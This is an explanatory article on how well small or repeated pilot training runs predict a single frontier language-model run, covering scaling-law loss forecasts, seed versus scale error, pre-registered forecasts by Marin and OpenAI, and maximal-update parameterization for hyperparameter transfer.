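# Can small-scale or multi-seed pilot runs predict how a single frontier training run develops?

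## Why do developers rely on pilot runs, and what must those runs predict?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and a training run turns that network from random numbers into a working model. The largest runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers normally do each one only once. Before that, they test their choices on cheaper runs, with smaller networks, less training, or several repetitions under different random conditions. These are called pilot runs (many papers write "proxy runs"), and the large run they are meant to predict is called the target run.

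Developers use pilot runs mostly to get a better model for their money. Safety researchers would like to use them to predict whether a model will acquire a dangerous ability or a bad disposition, and when during training, because they can rarely experiment on the target run itself.

### What happens in a training run

The network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A large model has many billions of them. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in the training text the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training program charges a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. The average penalty over T tokens is the loss:

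loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(next token | tokens before it)

The loss is 0.69 when the model gives the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 when it gives it a probability of one in a hundred. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and the cycle repeats with new text. This stage is called pretraining. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens behavior that scores highly.

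Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb estimates six FLOPs per parameter per token. *About Delphi* describes a family of models from Marin, an open research project. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 25 billion × 600 billion, or 9 × 10²² FLOPs, close to the 10²³ that Marin reports.

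The training recipe is everything the developer chooses: the network's architecture, the data, the optimizer, and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters). A scaling recipe is a rule for adjusting those settings as the model and the training length grow, and a scaling ladder is a series of increasingly large runs that follow the same rule. During a run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. The random seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, count the seed as part of the recipe. Keeping the two separate is more useful here, because a developer chooses a recipe for its merits but picks a seed without knowing how it will affect the run.

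### Why the target run happens once

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. That is 5,000 times the compute of Marin's largest run. Compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including reinforcement learning, according to a company statement relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

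Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert such figures into money by dividing the FLOPs by the number one chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. The Nvidia H800 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and they assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 percent of that peak. At 25 percent, a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs takes about 112 million chip-hours, or 47 days on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs around $225 million. Other values within their ranges give costs from $120 million to $560 million. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data in *The price of the frontier* also puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

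Price is only part of the reason nobody repeats these runs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final runs of the models it released, so it could have paid for a second copy of one of them. But a second copy yields a model about as good as the first, while the same money spent on experiments or a larger run can yield a better one. Developers would also learn little from a second copy about how much such runs vary, and ten copies of every final run would have used up the whole $5 billion.

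The rest of the budget went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and other research. Denain and Wu find the same pattern at two Chinese companies, where final runs took 12 percent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of the remainder paid for pilots in the strict sense. These percentages also measure dollars rather than operations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

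Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that companies spend this money because they want to know that their algorithms are right before they commit to a long and costly pretraining run. Grok 4 may show what happens when the algorithms are not right. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that it lacked the algorithmic improvements its competitors had found. If they are right, this is the kind of loss that pilot runs are meant to prevent.

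### The kinds of pilot

The most common pilot is a smaller model. A developer trains a scaling ladder, looks for a trend, and extends it to the target size. Developers can also train the full-size model on fewer tokens, which preserves the architecture exactly but doesn't show what happens late in training. A third option is to hold size and length fixed and change only the seed, to learn how much of a result is due to chance. Researchers almost always do this with small models because of the costs described above.

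Early checkpoints of the target run can also serve as pilots. They have the right size and seed, so developers only have to predict the rest of the same run. But they are available only after the developer has committed the chips, so they are more useful for deciding whether to stop the run than how to set it up. They are also easy to confuse with completed short runs, which can have a noticeably lower loss after the same number of tokens because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training.

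### The two gaps

A run's outcome, such as its loss, its test score or the presence of some internal mechanism, depends on the recipe, the scale and the seed. Repeating the run with every possible seed, while keeping the recipe and scale fixed, would produce a distribution of outcomes. The target run is one draw from the distribution at the target scale, which nobody has sampled more than once.

Write μ for the average outcome over all seeds at the target scale. Then the error of any forecast splits into two parts:

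target outcome − forecast = (μ − forecast) + (target outcome − μ)

The term μ − forecast is the scale gap, which comes from extending a trend beyond the sizes at which anyone has observed it. Training more small pilots makes the trend more precise over the range they cover, but the gap can still be large because the trend may bend at larger sizes.

The seed gap, target outcome − μ, is the difference between one run's outcome and the average over hypothetical runs that differ only in seed. Pilots use other seeds, so they cannot remove this gap. At best they can estimate its typical size, and small pilots estimate it for small models. The spread between seeds may grow or shrink with scale, so that estimate may not hold for the target run.

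How well an average over seeds predicts a single run depends on how the outcomes are distributed. If all seeds give similar results, the average can serve as a forecast of the single run. But suppose 16 of 20 small runs develop some mechanism, and the same proportion would do so at the target scale, which is a generous assumption. The average is then 0.8, although each run either develops the mechanism or doesn't. An 80 percent success rate is enough for a developer to choose this recipe over one that succeeds 30 percent of the time, but a safety researcher whose argument requires the mechanism to be present still has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

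### Four things to predict

Average loss is the easiest target for pilot runs to predict, because it averages over so many of the model's predictions that luck on any one of them hardly matters. It is also useful to know. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a measure of how well a pretrained model compresses the information in text, and as a way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

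Developers also use pilot runs to choose hyperparameters, which is a separate task from forecasting loss. To choose a learning rate, they need to know which value gives the lowest loss, but not what that loss will be. A series of pilots at increasing sizes might therefore find the right learning rate even if its loss forecast is off. It might also forecast the loss of one fixed recipe well without showing that a different learning rate would have done better. König and colleagues note that the best learning rate usually falls as models grow, so copying the pilots' best value is risky. The pilots need to predict how the learning rate should change with model size.

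Abilities such as writing a working program or solving a physics problem are less closely tied to pretraining loss than one might expect. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, relays figures from Anthropic in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal pretraining loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on a general index of capability. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a clearly lower index (137 against 149). Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and which, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not reflect. Loss may still be a good guide to what a model can do at the end of pretraining, but even a perfect forecast of it would leave much unknown about the model that people eventually use.

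Some abilities appear only in large models, so a pilot run on a model too small to have them cannot measure them.

The last target is the model's internal structure, meaning the identifiable mechanisms that produce its behavior and when they form. One such mechanism is an attention pattern that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. Two networks can reach the same loss, and even the same test scores, through different mechanisms. Anyone who wants to inspect a model for a particular mechanism also needs to know which checkpoints to examine, and a forecast of the final state doesn't provide that information.

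Predicting one of these targets well is therefore weak evidence that a developer can predict the others. When a developer says that training is predictable, it helps to know which target they predicted.

### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues offer a way of sorting out what can go wrong. They treat research on large models as a problem of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of interventions. Let ψ be the target recipe, a a change to it (more mathematical text in the data, say), and y the outcome of interest. The quantity a developer wants is

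τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

which is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. At frontier scale nobody can afford the experiment that would measure τ directly, and each cheaper substitute rests on assumptions. König and colleagues group the threats under four headings from the social sciences.

Statistical validity concerns whether an apparent effect could be noise. With two pilots per condition, the apparent benefit of the mathematical text might be an accident of the seeds. Internal validity concerns whether the effect has the supposed cause. If newer models reason better and were also trained on more mathematics, the mathematics may not be responsible, since much else changed in the same years. External validity concerns whether an effect that is real in the pilots also holds for the target recipe at the target scale. Construct validity concerns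 whether the experiment measured the right thing, which some privacy research does not. To find out how much a model memorizes from pretraining, researchers often fine-tune a finished model (train it further) on several passes over the sensitive text. This overstates memorization, because pretraining typically passes over a text once and models tend to forget what they saw early on.

Small-model pilots do well on two of these counts. The researcher controls what differs between the runs, which supports internal validity, and can train enough of them to reduce the noise. König and colleagues add that such pilots seldom threaten construct validity, because they keep the original treatment and outcome measure. This is true for loss but less reliable for abilities and dispositions, where a small model may be unable to attempt the test meant for the large one and the researcher has to substitute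 an easier test.

This leaves external validity, meaning whether a result carries over to a larger scale. König and colleagues say that pilot experiments alone cannot establish this and that someone has to check at the larger scale. As with the scale gap, the reason is that any set of small runs is compatible with many curves that agree over the observed range and diverge beyond it. Holding back the largest pilot as a test helps, but it supports the trend only up to the size of that pilot. On this view, calling a trend a "scaling law" is itself a claim that the trend continues.

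The framework fits the developer's question better than the safety researcher's. τ compares expectations, and a recipe can be better on average even if the one run that matters turns out badly. König and colleagues' definitions can cover this problem, since a different seed makes a different recipe, and whether a result carries over between seeds is then a question of external validity. But König and colleagues focus on scale and differences between recipes, and transfer between seeds needs separate evidence.

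Other research designs avoid the jump in scale but have other problems. Researchers can compare full-size models that companies have released, but those models differ in too many ways at once, and developers have increasingly tuned their data to the benchmarks. Researchers can also experiment within a single large run, for instance by including some documents and leaving out others. But all the documents then act on the same parameters, so the effect of one can distort the measurement of another.

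König and colleagues accept that confidence can grow without repeating every experiment at full size. There can be theoretical reasons to expect a trend to continue, and researchers in a field can build up a record of which extrapolations have held. For pretraining loss, that record is fairly good. Marin, for example, published a forecast of the final loss of its 10²³-FLOP run in advance. The forecast used 1/300 of the run's compute and came within 0.2 percent of the actual loss.

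## How accurately do small runs forecast the loss of a large one?

To forecast a loss, developers fit a formula called a scaling law to the losses of their pilot runs and evaluate it at the size of the target run. Teams that tightly control their training recipe have forecast the loss to within 1 percent. Whether 1 percent is a small error depends on how fast the loss is still falling at the target size.

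### The formulas

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how training loss falls along a power law as developers add parameters, data or compute. In a pure power law, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, so the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In an influential version that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, loss was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent.

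That line can't go on forever, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, used a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data, and their sum is the reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

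Since compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against tokens. With the best split at every budget, the formula becomes

L(C) = E + k · C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

which gives γ ≈ 0.15 for the exponents above. Researchers can also find the best split by experiment. They train several models on the same budget, from small ones on many tokens to large ones on few, and the losses plotted against model size form a U. The bottom of the U is the best model for that budget. This is the IsoFLOP method, and the scaling law is then a curve through the bottoms of successive U's.

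The formula suits runs that have plenty of data and use each text about once, but it is inaccurate for other runs. It gives an infinite loss for a model with no training data, although a model that assigns equal probability to 128,256 possible tokens has a loss of only 11.8. It also implies that a larger model is always better on a fixed dataset, but a large model trained repeatedly on a small dataset can start to memorize it and do worse on new text.

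### A worked extrapolation

Suppose the true curve for some recipe is

L(r) = 1.70 + 1.00 · r^(−0.15)

where r is a run's compute divided by that of the largest pilot. The developer has pilots from r = 0.01 to r = 1 and wants to know the loss at r = 300. The table compares the true curve with two wrong ones, both drawn to match the smallest and largest pilots exactly. One has a floor of 1.60 and the other has no floor.

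| Compute relative to the largest pilot | True curve (floor 1.70) | Floor 1.60 | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.695 | 3.695 | 3.695 |
| 0.1 | 3.113 | 3.118 | 3.159 |
| 1 | 2.700 | 2.700 | 2.700 |
| 10 | 2.408 | 2.397 | 2.308 |
| 300 | 2.125 | 2.095 | 1.830 |
| 10,000 | 1.951 | 1.903 | 1.441 |

The curve without a floor is 14 percent too low at r = 300, but the developer would probably notice the problem beforehand because the curve also misses the middle pilot's loss by 0.046. The error in the curve with the wrong floor is harder to notice because it stays within about 0.006 across the pilots' range. Beyond that range, it grows to 0.011 at ten times the largest pilot, 0.030 at 300 times and 0.048 at 10,000 times.

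An error of 0.1 in the floor is realistic. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla formula in 2024 to data they had reconstructed from the original paper, they got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69.

An error in the fitted exponent also matters more the further the forecast extrapolates. If the exponent is too small by δ, extrapolating by a factor of r makes the forecast of the reducible loss too high by a factor of r^δ. With δ = 0.01, the forecast is 6 percent too high at r = 300 and almost 10 percent too high at r = 10,000.

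Expressing these errors as percentages of total loss understates them, because most of the total is irreducible. At r = 300 in the example, an error of 1 percent of total loss is 0.021, or 5 percent of the reducible loss. Lowering the loss by that much would take about 40 percent more compute. An error of 0.2 percent corresponds to about 7 percent more compute.

### The Delphi forecast

Marin's Delphi suite, published in May 2026, is a real extrapolation over the same distance. Marin trained IsoFLOP grids at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upward and fitted its scaling law to the smaller models. One grid point at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs has 6.7 billion parameters but only 7 billion training tokens, a deliberately lopsided split that helps trace one side of the U-shaped curve of loss against model size. The 25-billion-parameter target run had about 25 tokens per parameter.

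Marin kept the best models at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs out of the fit, so others can check the trend at roughly 3, 30 and 300 times the top of the fitted range. It trained these models with several random seeds and used the same suite to forecast benchmark scores.

Such a curve is smooth only if every model on it is trained about equally well. If the large models had a poorly chosen learning rate, for example, the curve would bend for reasons unrelated to size. Delphi's scaling recipe therefore sets the hyperparameters by rules. One rule multiplies the learning rate by (2.5 billion / training tokens)^0.3, which is 0.74 for the 7-billion-token model and 0.19 for Marin's target run on 628 billion tokens. The optimizer also keeps each of the network's main weight matrices at its initial overall size, which removes the need for weight decay, a setting developers would otherwise have to adjust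 with scale.

Marin's error of 0.2 percent is small even when measured against reducible loss, which is a stricter test. In the worked example, a developer with an error that small would have estimated the loss floor to within about 0.015, unless two errors cancelled out.

### Mixture-of-experts runs

Marin's next large models were mixtures of experts, which contain many subnetworks (experts) and send each token through only a few of them. The first had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. Its training compute was again about 10²³ FLOPs, since only active parameters count.

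Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) relays a post in which Percy Liang, one of Marin's founders, gave the pre-registered loss as 2.252, and reports that the run achieved a lower loss. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, puts the result within 1 percent of the forecast. Together these reports place the final loss between about 2.23 and 2.252. A lower loss is better for the developer, but a loss 1 percent below the forecast is as large a forecasting error as one 1 percent above it.

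*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that a second mixture-of-experts model, Snowball, also finished within 1 percent of its target. Snowball had 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and trained on 10 trillion tokens. Both models' errors could be several times Delphi's, though "within 1 percent" is only an upper limit.

In August 2026 Marin launched a run with 535 billion parameters (23 billion active) and 18 trillion tokens. Six times active parameters times tokens gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about 25 times the compute of Delphi's largest run and 1/200 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a standard set of test texts, based on runs 300 times smaller. Pretraining ended on November 5, but the evidence on the forecast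 is an interim report from Hall, who wrote about two weeks after launch that the run was in line with Marin's predictions.

Even the final score will be an imperfect test of the forecast. Open Athena called the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team planned to improve the model during the run. Dial records a mid-run update to the data mix, then a second phase of the mix and two increases in the length of text the model reads at once. Only a worse score than forecast would clearly count against the forecast, because a better one could come from these improvements or from an error in the original law.

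### Why the date of a forecast matters

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report describes forecasting the model's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to models that used at most 1/10,000 of its compute. OpenAI reported that it made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and that the final loss was close to it. But outsiders learned of the forecast and the outcome at the same time, so they have to rely on OpenAI's account of which came first.

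The order matters because a researcher fitting a scaling law must choose which pilots to include, which to discard as failures, whether to allow a floor, and on which text to measure loss. These choices can noticeably change the fitted exponents. In the worked example, someone who already knew that the target had reached 2.095 could choose the floor of 1.60 and report an almost perfect fit. If it had reached 2.125, they could have chosen 1.70 and reported the same. Even an honest researcher could do this, since it is easy to find good reasons for whichever choice fits better.

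Publishing the forecast first rules this out. It also makes failures visible, provided the forecast is specific enough and the developer reports the result. A company that forecasts privately can choose to publish only the successes.

Marin's record here is good, but it is short and comes from one organization. Dial also says a pre-registered forecast is only meaningful if the team works on the forecast and picks an architecture it trusts to scale predictably. For the 535-billion-parameter run, a design far from the earlier ones had to offer a larger advantage to make up for losing the evidence that those designs were stable. That is sensible engineering, but it means Marin's record shows how predictable training is for teams that choose their recipes partly for predictability. A company that adopts a riskier design to get a better model may see larger forecast errors.

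### Getting more out of the pilots

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) is the broadest comparison of fitting methods. It uses losses from 485 published models to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws, and tests each law by forecasting the loss of a model left out of the fit. Forecasts improved substantially when the fit included losses from intermediate checkpoints as well as final losses, which gives many points on the curve per run without extra training. The paper recommends discarding checkpoints from before about 10 billion tokens because their losses are noisy.

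They also found that, other things being equal, pilots close to the target in size forecast best, but that seed noise can make several small models more useful than one larger one. For example, suppose the floor is known and a developer fits a straight line to the logarithms of the reducible losses of the worked example's two pilots, at r = 0.01 and r = 1. The forecast at r = 300 then has about 2.6 times the seed noise of a single pilot, because a small error in the slope grows with distance. Averaging four seeds at each size lowers this to 1.3 times. Keeping one seed at each size but making the larger pilot ten times bigger lowers it only to 1.6 times, and uses more than twice as much compute as the repeated runs.

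Repeating the pilots does not correct a wrong estimate of the loss floor. In the example, the larger pilot would reduce that error at r = 300 from 0.030 to 0.020. It would also double the gap between the right and wrong curves within the pilots' range, to about 0.013, making the mistake easier to spot. A developer should therefore repeat the pilots if their results scatter widely, but train a larger one if the results already lie on a smooth curve.

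Choshen and colleagues put the best error one can expect at about 4 percent, because results vary between seeds. Marin's errors are far smaller, probably because Marin fitted a ladder of runs built for the purpose, while Choshen and colleagues used models that other people had trained for other reasons. The 4 percent figure is a better guide for someone who has to forecast from whatever models are available.

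Researchers can also forecast the end of a run from its own early checkpoints. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* does this for midtraining, a later stage in which a pretrained model is trained further on a more specialized data mix. It fits a curve to the first part of a single run's loss on mathematical text and extends it to the end. Bu, Han, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, combine ordinary scaling laws with optimization theory to describe a run at any moment and any scale. They cover evaluation metrics and the size of the weights as well as loss, and test the method across architectures, optimizers and hyperparameters.

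### The recipe and the data must stay fixed

All these forecasts assume that the target run follows the same scaling recipe as the pilots. The individual settings may change, as long as the rule that sets them doesn't. For the 535-billion-parameter run, Dial gives this rule for one of the learning rates:

learning rate = 0.087571 · tokens^(−0.3461) · width^(−0.3448) · √(tokens per batch)

A batch is the amount of text that the model processes before each update. Under the recipe, a run with four times the batch size gets twice the learning rate, other things being equal, and still belongs on the same ladder. If a developer changed the batch size but not the learning rate, the run would follow a different recipe, and the pilots would no longer be much use for predicting its result.

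A change of architecture can shift the loss by far more than the errors discussed so far. Hall reports that the 129-billion-parameter model's recipe was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's. With an exponent of 0.15, a gain equivalent to 6.7 times the compute lowers the reducible loss by a quarter. At r = 300 in the worked example, that would be about 5 percent of total loss, or 25 times the error of the Delphi forecast. Delphi's law could therefore forecast the new model's loss very poorly, even if it were exactly right for Delphi's recipe.

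The data mix also affects loss, because some text is easier to predict. Snowball's training data contained more code, which lowers training loss, so Dial warns that its loss is not comparable with that of the 129-billion-parameter model. Measuring every model on the same test texts removes this problem, but a new mix also changes what the model learns and therefore its loss on those texts. Developers can plan a change of data in advance and include it in the pilots. If they decide on a change halfway through the target run, as companies may well do when better data turns up, the original forecast no longer describes that run.

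## Why would a small and a large network train in the same way?

Developers can find the rules of a scaling recipe by tuning several small models and fitting a formula to the best settings, or they can derive some of the rules from the structure of the network. The best-known derivation is maximal-update parameterization (µP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021. It sets the initial weights and learning rates so that one update changes the values in every layer by about the same amount at any width (the number of values a layer passes to the next). Networks of different widths that follow µP have nearly the same best learning rate. If they are wide enough, they also share loss curves and individual predictions, at least early in training.

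### One update in a narrow and a wide network

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, explain the problem with a network that has one input, one output and n hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies the input x by a weight Uᵢ. The output adds up the hidden values, each multiplied by a second weight Vᵢ:

f(x) = Σ VᵢUᵢx

Under standard scaling, the initial weights Uᵢ are random with variance 1, and the Vᵢ are random with variance 1/n. For x = 1, the output is then a sum of n terms of typical size 1/√n. The terms have random signs, so they mostly cancel, and the sum has a typical size of √n · 1/√n = 1. Narrow and wide networks therefore start with outputs of similar size.

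Now take one step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1. The gradient for Vᵢ is proportional to Uᵢ, and the gradient for Uᵢ is proportional to Vᵢ. The new weights are Vᵢ + θUᵢ and Uᵢ + θVᵢ, where θ depends on the training example and the error but not on the width. Multiplying out gives the new output:

f(x) = (Σ VᵢUᵢ + θ Σ Uᵢ² + θ Σ Vᵢ² + θ² Σ UᵢVᵢ) · x

Squares are never negative, so they can't cancel. Σ Uᵢ² is about n, the network's width, while Σ Vᵢ² is about 1. With a learning rate of θ = 0.01, θ Σ Uᵢ² is about 2.6 at width 256 and 41 at width 4,096, so the same learning rate changes the wide network's output 16 times as much.

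Dividing the learning rate by 16 brings that term back to 2.6. But it also divides θ Σ Vᵢ², the term from the change in the input weights U, by 16. The output weights would then learn at the old speed and the input weights much more slowly, so no single learning rate suits both. µP gives the Vᵢ an initial variance of 1/n², multiplies their learning rate by 1/n and multiplies the learning rate of the Uᵢ by n. The two terms become (θ/n) Σ Uᵢ² and θn Σ Vᵢ², and both are about θ at any width.

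### The rules for Adam

Developers usually train language models with the optimizer Adam, or its variant AdamW, rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step, however large its gradient is. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) derives the µP rules for Adam from two requirements. Values inside the network must neither explode nor vanish with width at the start of training, and each update must change them by an amount that doesn't depend on width.

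The embedding layer looks up n numbers for each token. Each number comes from a single weight, with no sum over the width, so the initial variance and the learning rate can both stay constant as the width grows.

Each value in a hidden layer is a sum over the n values of the previous layer, Σ Wᵢⱼhⱼ. At the start of training, the terms have random signs and largely cancel, so the sum is typically about √n times the standard deviation of the weights. Keeping its size constant as n grows requires the weight variance to fall as 1/n. During training, the change in Wᵢⱼ depends on hⱼ and tends to have either the same sign as hⱼ for all j or the opposite sign for all j. The n changes therefore add up rather than cancel, shifting the sum by about nη, where η is the learning rate. Keeping this shift constant requires η to fall as 1/n.

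The output layer also sums n values, and its learning rate falls as 1/n for the same reason. Giving its weights an initial variance of 1/n would keep the first outputs stable. But updates push the hidden values in a direction that correlates with the output weights, so the effects of those n changes can also add up instead of cancelling. µP therefore makes the initial variance of the output weights proportional to 1/n². Similarly, attention compares two lists of d numbers by multiplying them in pairs and summing the products. Training correlates the two lists, so µP divides the sum by d instead of the usual √d.

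Suppose a developer finds that a learning rate of 0.0032 works best at width 256 and wants to train a network of width 4,096. The developer uses standard initial weights at width 256 and applies the rules to scale up from that width.

| Layer | Initial standard deviation, width 256 | Initial standard deviation, width 4,096 | Learning rate, width 256 | Learning rate, width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
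| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Hidden | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0032 | 0.0002 |
| Output | 0.0625 | 0.0039 | 0.0032 | 0.0002 |

If the hidden values are about 1 in size and the changes fully reinforce each other, one update shifts a value in the next layer by 256 × 0.0032 = 0.82 in the small network and by 4,096 × 0.0002 = 0.82 in the large one. With the small network's learning rate, the shift in the large network would be 13.

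Yang and colleagues made this same jump in width when they ran a random search for hyperparameters on a 40-million-parameter model of width 256 and copied the best settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with width 4,096. The search used 7 percent as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. The comparison is imperfect, since the rerun used a different form of attention by mistake, and the µP model ran at higher numerical precision because it had kept diverging. Their experiment with BERT, an older language model, is more convincing. Training diverged when they copied settings from a 13-million-parameter model to BERT-large without µP, but with µP the copied settings gave a lower loss than the published ones (1.683 against 1.731).

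Some settings don't transfer this way. The best dropout rate, which developers set to prevent overfitting, depends on the amount of data as well as model size. The small model also can't be too small or train too briefly. Yang and colleagues suggest a width of at least about 256, four layers and 5,000 training steps.

### The infinite-width limit

Under µP the network's output behaves like an average over its hidden units rather than a sum. For a network with activation function φ, which each unit applies to its incoming value hᵢ, one can write

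f = (1/n) Σ wᵢ φ(hᵢ)

where the wᵢ are output weights of ordinary size. Each unit starts with random weights and so acts like a random draw. An average of many independent draws hardly varies, and at infinite width it doesn't vary at all. Two infinitely wide networks with different initial weights therefore start with the same output. They make the same errors on the first batch, and those errors change the distribution of their units in the same way, so the averages still agree after the update. Repeating the argument at every step shows that the two networks have the same loss curve and the same prediction on every input, even though their individual weights differ. A finite but wide network should come close to this limit, which is why the theory predicts similar training at different widths.

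The argument holds only if both networks are trained on the same data in the same order. It applies only to the part of the random seed that sets the initial weights, and a different data order can still change the result.

An earlier infinite-width theory described networks under standard scaling, where each training step changes the hidden values by an amount proportional to 1/√n for a network of width n. At infinite width the hidden values don't change at all, so the network can only recombine the random features that its hidden units computed from the input before training. Under µP, each step changes the hidden values by an amount that doesn't depend on width. This makes the µP limit a much better candidate for describing language models, which have to learn useful features from data.

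### How far real networks agree

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* by training networks of many widths under µP. In most experiments, they trained each network on fresh data throughout, as in a typical pretraining run. They used the widest network as a proxy for the infinite-width limit.

The width a network needed to match the limit depended on the task. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, a width of 128 was enough for one pass through the data. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, about 512 was enough for four passes. Four-layer language models needed about 4,000 for one pass through Wikitext-103, roughly 120 million tokens. These widths are realistic, since GPT-3 had a width of 12,288. But the training was very short. Marin's Snowball model trained on about 80,000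 times as many tokens as the Wikitext-103 models.

Wide networks were similar in more than their loss. Vyas and colleagues tracked each network's score for the correct answer on a single image or masked word, and the curves were almost the same for the wider networks. Attention patterns also became nearly identical as width grew. With a high learning rate, the loss on CIFAR-5m jumps up and down from batch to batch, and early in training even these jumps coincided across widths, which they did not do under standard scaling.

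On ImageNet and in language modeling, the agreement between widths lasted for only part of training. The narrower a network was, the sooner its loss drifted smoothly above that of the widest network. The same happened with GPT-2-style models trained on 2.5 billion tokens of web text.

To find out why, Vyas and colleagues trained several networks of the same width on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights, and averaged their outputs. This splits a narrow network's disadvantage into two parts:

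L(single) − L(infinite) = [L(single) − L(average)] + [L(average) − L(infinite)]

Here L(single) is the expected loss of one network, L(average) is the loss of the averaged outputs of many such networks, and L(infinite) is the loss in the infinite-width limit.

The difference L(single) − L(average) is the variance caused by the random initial weights. In theory, the variance of the predictions falls as 1/n, where n is the network's width, so a network 16 times as wide has one sixteenth of the variance, and averaging E networks divides it by E. On ImageNet, averaging more than three networks brought little further benefit.

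The remaining difference, L(average) − L(infinite), is the bias of narrow networks. An average of many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. The bias was much larger than the variance at narrow widths, and it was larger on harder tasks. In a loss forecast, the variance contributes to the seed gap and the bias to the scale gap. A developer who repeats a narrow pilot with ten sets of initial weights will learn a lot about the variance but not about the bias, which is the same in all ten runs.

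Vyas and colleagues trace the bias to how fast networks learn different parts of a task. In a simplified model, the loss after training time t is Σ cₖ² e^(−2λₖt), where cₖ is the share of the task in component k and λₖ is how fast the network learns it. Width hardly affected λₖ, but narrow networks had more of the task in components with a low λₖ. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks doesn't make them learn those components faster.

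A small difference in speed also matters more as training goes on. Suppose the error on some part of the task shrinks as e^(−λt) in an infinitely wide network and as e^(−λ(1 − c/n)t) in one of width n. The finite network's error is then larger by a factor of e^(λct/n), which grows with t. In this simple picture, a network twice as wide can train for twice as long before the gap reaches the same factor.

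Frontier developers don't hold t fixed, though. A network made 16 times as wide without adding layers has about 256 times as many parameters. At a constant number of tokens per parameter and a constant batch size, it trains for 256 times as many steps, so t/n rises by a factor of 16. The wider network might then be further from its infinite-width limit than the narrow one. Vyas and colleagues make no claim about this case, because they compared widths at equal training time. Theory also predicts that small finite-width effects shrink as 1/n, but late in training the losses they measured followed power laws with clearly different exponents on ImageNet and Wikitext-103. These results therefore don't settle whether loss curves coincide after a rescaling when training length grows with the model.

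### Depth and training length

Larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones. Each layer of a transformer, the standard language-model architecture, adds its output to a running total h. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, study how much to shrink these additions in a network with L layers:

h(next) = h + L^(−α) · F(h)

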